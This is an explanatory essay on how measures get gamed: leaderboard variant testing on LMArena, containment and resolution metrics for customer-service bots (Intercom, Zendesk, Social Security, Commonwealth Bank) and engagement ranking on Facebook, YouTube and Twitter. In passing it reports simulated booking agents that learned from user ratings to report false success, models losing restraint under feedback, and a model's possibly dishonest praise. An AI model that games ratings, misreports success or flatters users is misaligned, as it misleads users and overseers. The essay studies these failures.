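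Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the public model 15th of the 101 models that the research group was tracking at the time, on an index that combines many benchmarks. The experimental version's advantage with voters may therefore have come largely from its style, although Meta has not said how else the two differed. Meta's score was for a model that users did not receive. OpenAI had made a different mistake. It tested the model that users then received, HH, but the tests showed little about whether HH's praise was honest.

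### The dispute over private testing

Meta had also tested many versions in private. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 anonymous Meta models on the site before the release of Llama 4, and ten from Google. Companies did not have to publish the scores of the versions they rejected. Singh and colleagues argue that a company can therefore raise its score by submitting many variants and releasing the best, even if a rival with a single entry has better models on average. They acknowledge that several of them work at Cohere, which also enters models on the site.

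The researchers' simulations are weak evidence of the size of the effect. The paper reports a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. These figures cannot describe the same simulation, since more variants should give a larger gain. The site's operators, now called Arena, point out in their reply that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. Arena estimates the real gain at around 11 points after 50 variants with 3,000 votes.

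A rough calculation supports Arena's figure if the variants are equally good. With 3,000 votes, a score varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the highest of 50 scores should be about 2.25 standard deviations, or 14 points, above the true value. Variants from one company gain even less from luck because they tend to fail on the same questions. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate that 27 related variants need the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar they are.

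To test Arena, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly objects that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise, but a company that publishes only the higher score still benefits from it. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. This is only one pair, and its margins of error also overlap slightly, but real differences between candidates could well matter more than luck.

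Arena tries to correct for this by collecting new votes after release. If a company has tested more than ten models in parallel, the site marks the released model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes have arrived. These votes should remove the gain from luck. Arena argues that any substantial gain that remains must come from a better model, and that helping companies find their best model is "a good thing". This holds only if voters prefer better answers. If they prefer longer answers with emoticons, the new votes will still favor models that write that way. Willison objects that hiding the rejected scores rewards companies for gaming the site and deprives everyone else of useful information about the models.

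Arena's voters also differ from the users of any particular product. Singh and colleagues note that one published sample of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. To test whether a model could gain from learning what such people ask, they trained three copies of a small model, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% and 70% of the training data. On a set of 500 difficult requests from the site, the copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of contests against one of Meta's Llama models. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. Arena replies that a language model judged these contests, so they do not show how people would have voted. The results still show that a model can improve greatly on the requests of one site's visitors without improving its general knowledge.

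## How ticket-closure metrics shape customer-service bots

A customer-service bot can count as successful when the customer does nothing, unlike on LMArena, where a voter has to pick an answer. Companies still use counts of closed tickets to compare bots and to decide how many staff they need and how much to pay the bots' suppliers.

### What happens to a customer who gives up

The containment rate measures only whether a contact reached staff. Amazon's contact-centre software reports the inverse, the share of contacts that the bot hands over, according to AWS's *AI agent metrics*. Some companies call the containment rate the "deflection rate". But Fin's *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate*, a buyer's guide from the software company Intercom, also applies that term to people who open the chat window, read a help article and leave.

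A resolution rate is the share of contacts in which the company thinks the bot solved the problem. The log rarely contains proof, so companies infer a solution from the customer's silence or have a language model read the conversation. Amazon uses a "goal success rate", for which a language model judges whether the bot achieved the customer's main aim and whether the result was accurate and complete. In the missing parcel case, the model would read a polite exchange that ended with thanks.

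Microsoft's *Measuring What Matters* defines first-contact resolution as solving a customer's problem without a callback, transfer or follow-up. Companies estimate it from surveys or by checking whether the customer contacted them again. Customer satisfaction scores also come from surveys.

| Metric | What counts as success | A customer who gives up after an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Containment rate | The contact ends without staff | Success |
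| Resolution rate, inferred from silence | She doesn't ask for more help | Success |
| Resolution rate, judged by a language model | The conversation reads as if the bot solved the problem | Success, if the answer looks complete |
| First-contact resolution, from repeat contacts | No second contact about the same problem | Success, if she never returns |
| First-contact resolution, from a survey | She reports that the problem is solved | Missing, unless she responds |
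| Customer satisfaction | She gives a good rating | Missing, unless she responds |

Only the surveys give the customer a chance to report the failure, and Intercom's guide puts response rates at 2% to 8% of conversations, without citing a source. The guide also recommends asking vendors how many "resolved" conversations customers reopen within 24 or 48 hours, but that count misses customers who gave up and never came back.

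### When a vendor can bill for a resolution

Some vendors charge for each problem their bot resolves, which gives them a reason both to solve problems and to define "resolved" generously. In *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Sher explains how Intercom charges for its bot, Fin. Intercom charges $0.99 per resolution, whether it is "confirmed" (the customer responds to Fin's last answer with something like "Ok thanks") or "assumed" (the customer leaves without asking for more help).

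A business therefore pays when a frustrated customer leaves, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes her to a person, in which case Intercom doesn't charge. The business can also pay when a customer asks for a person but stops replying because Fin is set up to collect some details first. This seems to conflict with an assurance on the same help page that Intercom doesn't charge if a customer explicitly asks for a person.

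Intercom doesn't bill for answering a greeting or for a clarifying question that the customer ignores, and it cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help. It does charge $0.99 when Fin completes a procedure that the business designed to end with a handoff to staff, so Intercom doesn't always lose money on handoffs.

Even Intercom has described the rules incorrectly. In a post on its forum, *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a business customer writing as bosbeest complained about the way Fin assumes success. An Intercom employee replied that the company had wrongly told businesses at an event that a conversation wouldn't count as a resolution for billing if a member of staff replied after Fin. It does count, unless the customer asks for more help.

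Marshall (2025), in *Resolution is the only customer service outcome that matters*, criticises companies that count a chat as resolved because it timed out, and describes two checks that Zendesk, a competitor, uses instead. Fixed rules establish that the bot handled a genuine request from start to finish. A language model then reviews the conversation to judge whether the bot solved the problem, and the customer has 72 hours to come back.

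In May 2026 Zendesk began sorting resolutions into tiers. If the customer stays silent for 72 hours and the conversation passes the language model's review, it is a "verified resolution". If the conversation fails the review, it is a "contained resolution", which Zendesk doesn't charge for or count against the business's allowance. This second tier covers customers who may have given up.

The model still receives only the text of the conversation. The customer with the missing parcel would have 72 hours to complain, but the bot has told her to wait for the first 48. Under earlier rules in Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, the default window for the company's advanced chat bots was two hours from the first message, so the review would have happened before she could know whether the advice was good. If she then phoned, Zendesk would have treated the call as a separate interaction.

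Under Zendesk's earlier rules for automatic email replies, a ticket counted as resolved if the customer clicked on a suggested article and nobody added a reply within 72 hours, even if staff were simply busy. A slow support team could therefore improve its bot's score. In a comment on Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions*, one Zendesk customer reported checking 100 tickets and finding that the bot had not really resolved about 30% of them. The commenter added that staff may well take longer than 72 hours to reply in peak season. One company's count can't establish how common the problem was.

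Intercom warns in its guide that most vendors use their own AI to grade their own bot's work, which creates a conflict of interest if they also charge for each success. The same objection applies to Zendesk's language model and to Intercom's own billing, which can charge for a conversation when an unhappy customer stops replying, even without a grader.

### A thousand contacts

Suppose the shop receives 1,000 contacts a week, and then makes the hand-off to staff harder to find by putting it behind several more questions. (The figures are invented.)

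| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The bot solves the problem | 550 | 560 |
| The customer gives up | 150 | 290 |
| The customer reaches staff | 300 | 150 |
| Staff solve the problem | 270 | 135 |
| **Containment rate** | **70%** | **85%** |
| **Customers helped** | **82%** | **69.5%** |

Containment rises by 15 percentage points, but the share of customers who get help falls by 12.5 points. The change keeps 150 people from reaching staff, who solve 90% of the problems they receive. Staff would have solved 135 of these cases, while the bot solves ten.

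In general, if the shop keeps D of its N contacts away from staff, containment rises by D/N whatever happens to those customers. The share of customers helped changes by

D × (b − q) / N,

where b is the share of the diverted problems that the bot solves and q is the share that staff would have solved. Hiding the hand-off therefore helps customers only if the bot does better than staff with the people it keeps. Here b is about 7% and q is 90%.

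Most of the other metrics would not show the damage. If everyone who gave up had received an answer and left quietly, a vendor using Intercom's rules could bill for 850 resolutions instead of 700, or $841.50 instead of $693. A perfect language-model check would exclude the customers who gave up, but the bot's resolution rate would still rise from 55% to 56%, because the rate leaves out problems that staff no longer get the chance to solve. If the shop surveyed only the people who reached staff, its first-contact resolution rate would stay at 90%.

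The shop saves money because its staff handle half as many contacts. It might reasonably accept some loss of service for that saving, but a manager who looks only at containment would think there was no loss.

### Social Security's telephone figures

The US Social Security Administration pays retirement, disability and survivor benefits to 74 million people. In April 2025 it put an AI bot on its national telephone line. By July the agency was saying the bot handled nearly 41% of calls, according to KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot*. Marcela Escobar-Alava, the agency's chief information officer under President Biden, told KFF that her team had worked on a similar bot but wanted to clean up the policy information behind it before releasing the bot.

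Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Social Security Administration's inspector general to audit the agency's telephone figures. The inspector general's report, *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), found that the published figures were accurate and that service had improved over the year to September 2025. Of about 94 million calls, automation handled 35 million and staff handled 33 million. Callers abandoned another 23 million, and 3 million got a busy signal. The agency added the first two groups and reported 68 million callers served, 65% more than the year before.

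The 35 million is a containment figure, though, because it counts callers who used the automated system and didn't go on to an employee. The agency separately counted 3.8 million people who abandoned their calls inside that system between May and September, but that count included only those who hung up without giving a response or completing a task. Someone who asked a question, heard an irrelevant answer and hung up would apparently count as served. The 35 million also includes uses of older services, such as ordering a form from a menu, so it can't show how well the AI bot performed.

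Until April 2025 the agency also counted menu responses instead of calls, so a caller who chose two options counted twice. The inspector general accepted the count from May onwards as accurate, but did not report whether the agency had corrected the earlier months, which are part of the annual total. Automated calls rose from about 300,000 a month to almost 2.9 million. Some of that increase may come from double counting, although the agency had also greatly expanded its automated services.

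In the agency's survey, 87% of respondents said the agency had resolved their issue on first contact. The agency didn't offer the survey to people who had dealt only with automation, though they could comment through its website. Like the shop's unchanging 90%, the survey result could have stayed steady however badly the bot was doing.

The agency's main measure of waiting, "average speed of answer," was about 15 minutes for the year, but it counted anyone who immediately accepted a callback as having waited zero minutes. The 23.8 million people who received callbacks waited an average of 109 minutes. Another 9.3 million stayed on the line for an average of 59 minutes, according to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025). Across both groups, the average wait to reach a person was about an hour and a half.

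In July 2025 the agency removed most telephone figures from its website, keeping the average speed of answer, the share of calls answered within given times, the number of callers served and the number handled by automation. Frank Bisignano, the commissioner, told members of Congress that the waiting times were "discouraging" and might put people off calling. That may be true, but the remaining figures are the ones that automation and callbacks improve most easily.

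Waiting times did fall, with the average speed of answer dropping from 13.3 minutes in June to 7.5 in July, when the agency moved about 1,000 staff from its local offices to the telephones. The agency later credited new technology and automation for an average of 8 minutes in February 2026, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Inside SSA's Digital First Strategy to Modernize Services* (2026). That was no better than in July, but automation may still have helped keep waits short, since by then hundreds of the reassigned employees had returned to their old jobs.

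*How Social Security has gotten worse under Trump* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that managers also told staff to keep calls under seven minutes, which employees described as a push for volume over quality. An employee can meet that target without solving the caller's problem, just as a bot can close a ticket without resolving it.

### How callers respond

Callers who want a human agent learn to ask for one immediately. According to AARP's *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service*, callers with complicated problems can try to get past Social Security's bot by saying "agent", and the bot tells people to do this for some kinds of application. As more people learn this, the containment rate falls, even if the bot works as well as before. Callers who say only "agent" also leave no description of their problem for the agency to learn from.

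Others have to call again. John McGing, a former Social Security employee calling on behalf of his son, told KFF that the bot kept giving him stock answers to questions he hadn't asked, until it malfunctioned and put him through. Kristen Dama, a lawyer at a legal-aid organisation in Philadelphia, told AARP that the bot disconnects some of her clients once it classes their questions as answered, though she also thought it had improved dramatically since its launch. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 2023 report on bank chatbots warned of similar problems, including customers getting stuck in loops without reaching a person.

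How repeat contacts affect the metric depends on where customers seek help next. Suppose half of the 290 customers who gave up on the shop's bot try again.

| What the 145 customers do | Contacts in the bot's log | Contained | Containment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't return | 1,000 | 850 | 85% |
| Return to the bot and give up again | 1,145 | 995 | 87% |
| Return to the bot and get through to staff | 1,145 | 850 | 74% |
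| Telephone or visit a shop instead | 1,000 | 850 | 85% |

The containment rate is highest when the bot fails the same people twice, because each failure is counted as another success. It is lowest when they reach staff, even though this is the only outcome in the table where their getting help could be recorded in the bot's own log. If they go elsewhere, the bot's log doesn't change, and the extra work appears in another department's figures.

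Luhby reports in *Social Security says agents answer the toll-free phone line in 8 minutes* that Scotty Davis, a 66-year-old from Maine, spent about six hours trying to reach Social Security by telephone. He gave up and went to a local office, found it crowded, and returned the next morning two hours before it opened. A staff member fixed the problem within five minutes. Davis had been waiting for a person, so the bot wasn't the reason he gave up, but his case shows how a problem can disappear from the telephone figures without anyone solving it by telephone.

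### Commonwealth Bank and Klarna

Commonwealth Bank of Australia began using a voice bot on its enquiries line in June 2025 to find out what callers wanted and direct them to a specialist (iTnews, *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*). In July it announced that it no longer needed 45 customer-service jobs. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*. But the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* reports that, according to staff, calls were rising and the bank was offering overtime and making team leaders answer telephones.

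The union took the dispute to Australia's Fair Work Commission, and in August the bank reversed the cuts. The bank told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and apologised to the employees. The union said managers admitted they hadn't properly considered that the increase in calls would continue for months.

The bank's claim about the bot and the union's claim about the workload could both be true. If calls would otherwise have risen by 5,000 a week and the bot handled 2,000, staff would still have had 3,000 more calls than before. The bank would then have mistaken the bot's contribution for a fall in the total. Some of the extra calls might also have come from people the bot had failed to help, but the public statements don't include the figures needed to test this.

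Commonwealth Bank has since gone further with automation. Rachel Round, one of its managers, said the bank resolved about 84.6% of self-service messaging contacts "end-to-end in the messaging channel" in May 2026, according to iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank*. Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts* reports that hundreds of outsourced chat jobs have gone. The 84.6% could be a real achievement, but it is hard to interpret without knowing what happened to customers who left the chat, because one who telephoned the next day might also count as resolved within the channel.

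Information Age reports that Klarna, the Swedish payments company, also promoted AI as a replacement for customer-service staff and later rehired some of the people it had replaced. The rehiring suggests that Klarna had overestimated how much of their work its chatbots could do. It's unclear whether a misleading metric was responsible, since a company might also rehire because it has more customers or because its customers prefer talking to people.

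### Misread metrics and trained models

In the Social Security and Commonwealth Bank cases, people chose what to count or misjudged what a count implied. Neither outcome requires a model that had learned to game the metric to explain it. There appears to be no publicly documented case of a customer-service bot that learned, through training on closed tickets or similar metrics, to end contacts without solving the problem.

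Social Security's bot gives irrelevant answers and hangs up on people, while the agency counts many of those calls as served. The bot's limited set of answers is enough to explain the irrelevant replies, whether or not the way calls are counted has shaped it. The inspector general describes a system that answers 74 frequently asked questions, and former officials told KFF they had heard that the agency used stock answers without adapting them to individual circumstances. AARP writes that the bot "learns as it goes" because it uses generative AI, but the inspector general reports only that the agency reviews transcripts to find problems and make improvements.

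Companies use customer-service conversations to improve their bots. Airbnb used its support agents' judgements of drafts rather than closed tickets. Intercom advertises that every problem its customers' staff solve helps improve its bot, Fin, but this is not evidence that Intercom rewards Fin for assumed resolutions.

The lack of a public case in a deployed support bot is only weak evidence that this doesn't happen. To establish a case, outsiders would need to know what the company rewarded in training, give the old and new versions the same problems, and find out whether customers got what they needed. Vendors have little reason to publish all of this. The simulated booking agents did learn from user ratings to report false success.

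Even without any training, an A/B test judged by containment would lead the shop to choose the arrangement that hides the staff.

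## How engagement ranking changed what people posted: Facebook, YouTube and Twitter

The effects of metrics are much better documented for social networks than for customer-service companies, which publish little about how their metrics affect their bots. A former employee disclosed internal Facebook documents, YouTube has explained several changes to its recommendations, and researchers have compared Twitter's ranked feed with an unranked one. These networks choose what to show largely by predicting how people will react. Anyone who wants an audience can see which posts do well and make more like them, so a new ranking can change what people post as well as the order in which posts appear.

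### Points for meaningful interaction

During 2017 Facebook's users commented, liked and reshared less, and wrote fewer posts about their own lives. Staff feared people might eventually leave. In January 2018 chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed, the ranked list of posts at the centre of the site, would favour interaction with friends and family over videos and articles from publishers. He said this would be better for people's well-being, and that he expected them to spend less time on Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, report from internal documents that the company also wanted to reverse the decline in user activity.

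Facebook called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, and built the first version in little more than a month. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* draws on documents disclosed by Frances Haugen, a former product manager, to describe how Facebook decided how much weight to give each kind of feedback. The company surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds they found meaningful to give and receive. It also analysed experiments in which some posts got a few extra likes or comments, to predict how many more posts people would write in response. The weights therefore depended partly on how much each kind of feedback encouraged people to post.

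| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

(Hagey and Horwitz report that accepting an invitation earned 30 points.) A comment counted as significant if it contained at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. Facebook could then reduce the points based on how well the people knew each other, multiplying by 0.5 for members of the same group and by 0.3 for strangers.

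The ranking software estimates how likely a user is to react to each post in each way. It can take more than 10,000 signals into account, according to Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*. Much simplified, a post's score is

sum over all reactions of (points for the reaction × probability of the reaction).

Two posts with invented probabilities show how the scoring works. A photo of a friend's dog has a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a significant comment, so it scores 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. A post about whether immigrants are ruining the town has a 5% chance of a like, a 3% chance of an angry reaction and a 4% chance of a significant comment, so it scores 0.05 + 0.15 + 1.2 = 1.4. Hostile comments earn as many points as kind ones of the same length. If the people reacting are strangers to the author, the discount lowers the second post's score to 0.42,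 below the dog photo's. But if a friend reshares the post and the people arguing about it know that friend, it keeps its full score.

### What publishers and parties told Facebook

The change worked by Facebook's own measures. In tests in August 2018, it slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of daily users. Reports of the documents differ on time spent. Hagey and Horwitz say it fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but Metz, citing a 2019 note, reports that people spent longer looking at their feeds. When Facebook's data scientists surveyed users in summer 2018, though, many said their feeds had got worse.

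That autumn Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook by email. A BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking the company or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's articles about animals and self-care reached few people. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

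BuzzFeed had its own reasons to complain, since its traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year, but a Facebook researcher found a similar pattern in Facebook's data. Links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the posts containing them drew more negative comments. The researcher also looked at 13 other popular publishers and sites and found that the problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed. Upsetting news may attract both clicks and angry comments under any ranking, so the correlation doesn't show that the 2018 change was responsible. Still, a publisher short of traffic would have learned from its own figures that negative comments went with more clicks.

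Political parties reported the most specific changes. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had caused its posts to go from half negative to 80% negative, according to an internal report by two Facebook researchers in April 2019. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They claimed to try to avoid them, but "ultimately 'you use what works'". The researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India, and some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions towards what did well on Facebook.

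These are the parties' own accounts, and a party that attacks its opponents may prefer to blame an algorithm. Nobody seems to have checked the Polish estimate against the posts. Hagey and Horwitz also cite research by the security firm Constella Intelligence, which found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics rose by 43% in the 15 months after the 2017 clashes over Catalan independence. The secession crisis alone could have caused that increase. The parties' accounts are more believable because the complaints came from several countries and described conduct that made the parties look bad.

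Ranking may also have changed whom people befriended. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) describes a 2018 presentation in which an employee argued that ranking leaves almost no downside to accepting a friend request, because the software hides posts from friends who turn out to be boring. In the employee's view, people then accumulate contacts they hardly care about, share less about themselves, and give bad content more ways to spread. Colleagues disagreed in the comments. The employee also noted that usage drops immediately wherever Facebook turns ranking off.

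### Changing the formula

Facebook's researchers traced much of the harm to reshared posts, which they found were unusually likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and violent content. One part of the formula, "downstream MSI", promoted a post if the software predicted that people would share or comment on it further along a chain of reshares. In early tests, weakening this part reduced false content, and in spring 2020 Facebook weakened it for posts about politics and health. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on such problems, proposed going further. Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but according to her memo he would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

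This condition is hard for a fix to meet. If people are reacting to a post because it is false or infuriating, showing it to fewer of them will remove some reactions, and the improvement will look like a loss when measured by the number of reactions.

Facebook took three years to correct the weight it gave the angry emoji. From 2017, it counted each emoji reaction as five likes, on the theory that choosing an emoji took more effort than pressing "like" and so showed that a post had made a stronger impression. But people also use "angry" to object to a post. Zuckerberg once encouraged a user to press it to show dislike, even though this would bring up more posts of the same kind.

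Facebook users pressed "angry" 429 million times a week and "like" 63 billion times. Even at five points each, the angry reactions together were worth only about 3% as much as the likes. They mattered because they were concentrated on certain posts. In 2019, Facebook's data scientists found them "much more frequent" on misinformation, toxic political posts and low-quality news.

In 2018 Facebook cut the value of every emoji reaction to four likes. In 2019 it rejected a proposal to weight emotions differently, and a staff member later wrote that "the voice of caution won out". In 2020, after research showed that people disliked getting angry reactions to their own posts, the company reduced all reactions to one and a half likes. That September it set "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. A planning document from July shows that staff had asked the communications department whether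 zero or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public.

After the change, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active on the site as before. Merrill and Oremus conclude that there had been no trade-off between reducing such content and keeping users active. The change to the angry reaction may not explain the whole improvement, because Facebook changed other parts of the formula in the same period. For example, it stopped counting single-character comments, which had been worth 15 likes each and which people had used to push posts up the feed.

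Lowering a weight was also more reliable than demoting bad posts one by one. Facebook's usual demotion halved a post's score. The average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that some reached a billion. A post with a score that high could lose half of it and stay at the top of the feed.

Facebook disputes many of the conclusions drawn from these documents. "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," said its spokesman Andy Stone, citing research that showed partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Another spokesperson said that meaningful engagement with friends and family is better for people's well-being than the alternative, according to Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*. In *What the Wall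 Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021), then the company's head of global affairs, accused the newspaper of cherry-picking quotations and denied that Facebook systematically ignored inconvenient research.

Facebook's researchers had claimed that the new ranking weights gave publishers and political parties a reason to post more attacks. Neither Stone in his statement nor Clegg in his article addressed that claim, though Stone's point is a good answer to the broader charge that Facebook is to blame for polarisation as a whole.

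### YouTube's move from views to watch time

By then, YouTube had already replaced one faulty measure with another. In early 2011 its engineers set their recommendation software to maximise clicks, and the number of views shot up, according to Business Insider. A view counted even if the viewer left after four seconds. Some uploaders were good only at getting clicks. Cristos Goodrow, the engineer in charge of recommendations, told WNYC Studios about videos whose preview picture showed a boxer being knocked out, when the video contained only someone talking about the fight. A group known as the "Reply Girls" copied the tags of popular videos so that their own would appear alongside them, and showed their cleavage in the preview picture to attract clicks.

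In 2012 YouTube began favouring videos that increased people's viewing time, including time spent on whatever they watched next. Views immediately fell by 20%. Total viewing time rose, which YouTube took as a sign that people were happier with what they found.

Creators started to adapt before YouTube had finished explaining the change. Some made their videos shorter, hoping that more viewers would reach the end, and others made them longer to collect more minutes. YouTube warned both groups that this might backfire, but creators still had an incentive to pad their videos. Suppose viewers watch on average 70% of a four-minute video and 40% of a twelve-minute one on the same subject. The short video gets 2.8 minutes per view and the long one 4.8. Because YouTube counted the whole session, the long video would lose this advantage if it bored people so much that they left the site, but not if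 they merely put up with it.

Watch time also counts minutes that people later wish they had spent differently. Goodrow acknowledges this in the company's account, *On YouTube's recommendation system*, where he describes staying up late watching random videos. YouTube therefore asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts the time as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. A model trained on these answers predicts everyone else's ratings, much as a chatbot's reward model predicts preferences. YouTube checks the predictions against survey answers held back from training. Those answers come only from people who fill in surveys, so the check can't show whether the model is right about people who don't.

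Satisfaction was an inadequate measure too, because, as Goodrow points out, someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. In 2019 YouTube began to reduce recommendations of "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. It identified them using software trained on human evaluators' judgements. In the United States, people then spent 70% less time watching borderline videos that YouTube had recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. Fortune (2019) reported that the company was still working on a better general measure, "quality watch time", but had not decided how to calculate it.

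YouTube says these corrections did it little harm. When it demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months compared with leaving them alone. This resembles Facebook's experience with the angry reaction, though both results come from the companies themselves. YouTube also argues that borderline videos aren't especially engaging, because flat-Earth videos get few views on average. That argument is weaker, since such videos may interest few people but keep those people watching for hours.

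### Anger on Twitter

It is hard to tell from engagement figures whether a feed shows more anger than people want, because people choose whom to follow and some choose angry accounts. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) separated the effect of Twitter's ranking from that choice. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. Each user judged both sets, so differences between users can't explain the results.

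The table gives the difference between the ranked and chronological tweets in standard deviations, a measure of how much the chronological tweets varied.

| | Ranked minus chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
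| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed. Yet users only slightly preferred its tweets overall, and they liked its political tweets less than those they would have seen without the ranking. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranking to make readers happier and less angry. They reasoned that companies choose rankings that bring people back, and that pleasant feelings would do so. Readers did feel slightly happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

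The researchers then simulated a feed based on what people said they wanted, keeping the ten tweets each person had rated highest out of about twenty. It was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's ranked feed. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, and the new feed did not significantly change how people felt about either side compared with the ranked feed. A variant that used hostility to break ties between equally popular tweets avoided this problem. Both versions had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so it is unclear what either would do on a real network, where users might find opponents' posts they were glad to read.

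The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the audit covered little more than two weeks. It can't show whether the ranking had changed what people wrote.

### Learning to post outrage

In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) studied whether Twitter users expressed more moral outrage after their outraged tweets received more likes and shares. They defined moral outrage as anger or disgust at a perceived wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish. They trained a classifier on 26,000 tweets to recognise it, then applied the classifier to 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 people. When someone's outraged tweets received twice the usual number of likes and shares, that person expressed 2% to 3% more outrage the next day. The estimate controls for how much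 the person tweeted, how many followers they had, and how much feedback their other tweets received.

The effect was small, and smaller still for people who had been on Twitter longer. Brady and colleagues suggest that these users may already have learned what their followers like. They also argue that small effects can add up across a network or for a politician with many followers, although their estimate covers only one day at a time. The correlation from one day to the next might also have other causes. For example, a scandal that grows over a weekend could bring more likes on Saturday and more outrage on Sunday.

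Two experiments with 120 people each addressed this doubt. Participants scrolled through a feed from an imaginary network, then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, with an incentive to collect as many likes as possible. When outrage earned more likes on average, the odds of choosing it rose by 3% to 10% a round. People who had first seen a feed full of outrage started out choosing it more often and learned less from the likes.

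In the second experiment, neutral tweets earned more likes for half the participants, and these people learned to post neutral tweets. People can therefore learn either restraint or outrage from likes. The researchers had given participants a reason to seek likes, so the experiments show that people can learn this way, while the Twitter data suggest that they do so without being told to. Neither method measured whether people felt the outrage they learned to express.

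Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking favoured angry tweets, and Brady and colleagues found that feedback encourages people to write more of them. If ranking doubled the audience for someone's outraged tweets, and likes doubled too, that person would express 2% to 3% more outrage the next day, by Brady and colleagues' estimate. No single study followed the whole loop on the same users.

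### Why switching off the ranking may show little effect

An experiment on a few users can miss most of how ranking changes what people post. Suppose 20% of posts are hostile and a network's ranking doubles their audience. Hostile posts then make up 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8), or 33%, of what people see. If political parties and publishers notice and raise the hostile share of what they post to 40%, that figure rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or 57%.

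If researchers give some users a chronological feed at this point, 40% of the posts those users see are hostile, instead of 57%, and the 17-point difference looks like the effect of ranking. But only 20% of the posts people saw before ranking were hostile, so the full effect is 37 points. The comparison between feeds misses 20 of those points because users with the chronological feed read the same authors, and ranking has already changed what those authors post.

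Milli and colleagues discuss this as one limitation of an experiment by Guess and colleagues (2023). The experiment found no significant effects of Facebook's and Instagram's ranking on hostility between political camps, at intervals from two weeks to three months. This is good evidence against a strong, fast effect of a person's own feed on their attitudes, but much weaker evidence about how the feed's existence affects what parties post. Clegg later cited a growing body of research as showing little evidence that Meta's features "alone" cause harmful polarisation. A critic at Tech Policy Press objected that "alone" makes the claim empty, since no serious person thinks social media is the only cause.

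Experimental design aside, the attitudes may also resist change because people already hold political views when they come to these platforms. Research on YouTube found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, which suggests that many had gone looking for those channels.

### From feeds to chatbots

A feed selects among posts by people who adapt in order to be seen, whereas a chatbot writes the content itself, for one reader. BuzzFeed's writers and the Polish party's social media team adapted over months of watching their figures. A chatbot adapts during training. The Spanish parties at least said they tried not to attack their opponents. A model has only the restraint its developers trained into it, and in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, models lost that restraint within a few rounds.

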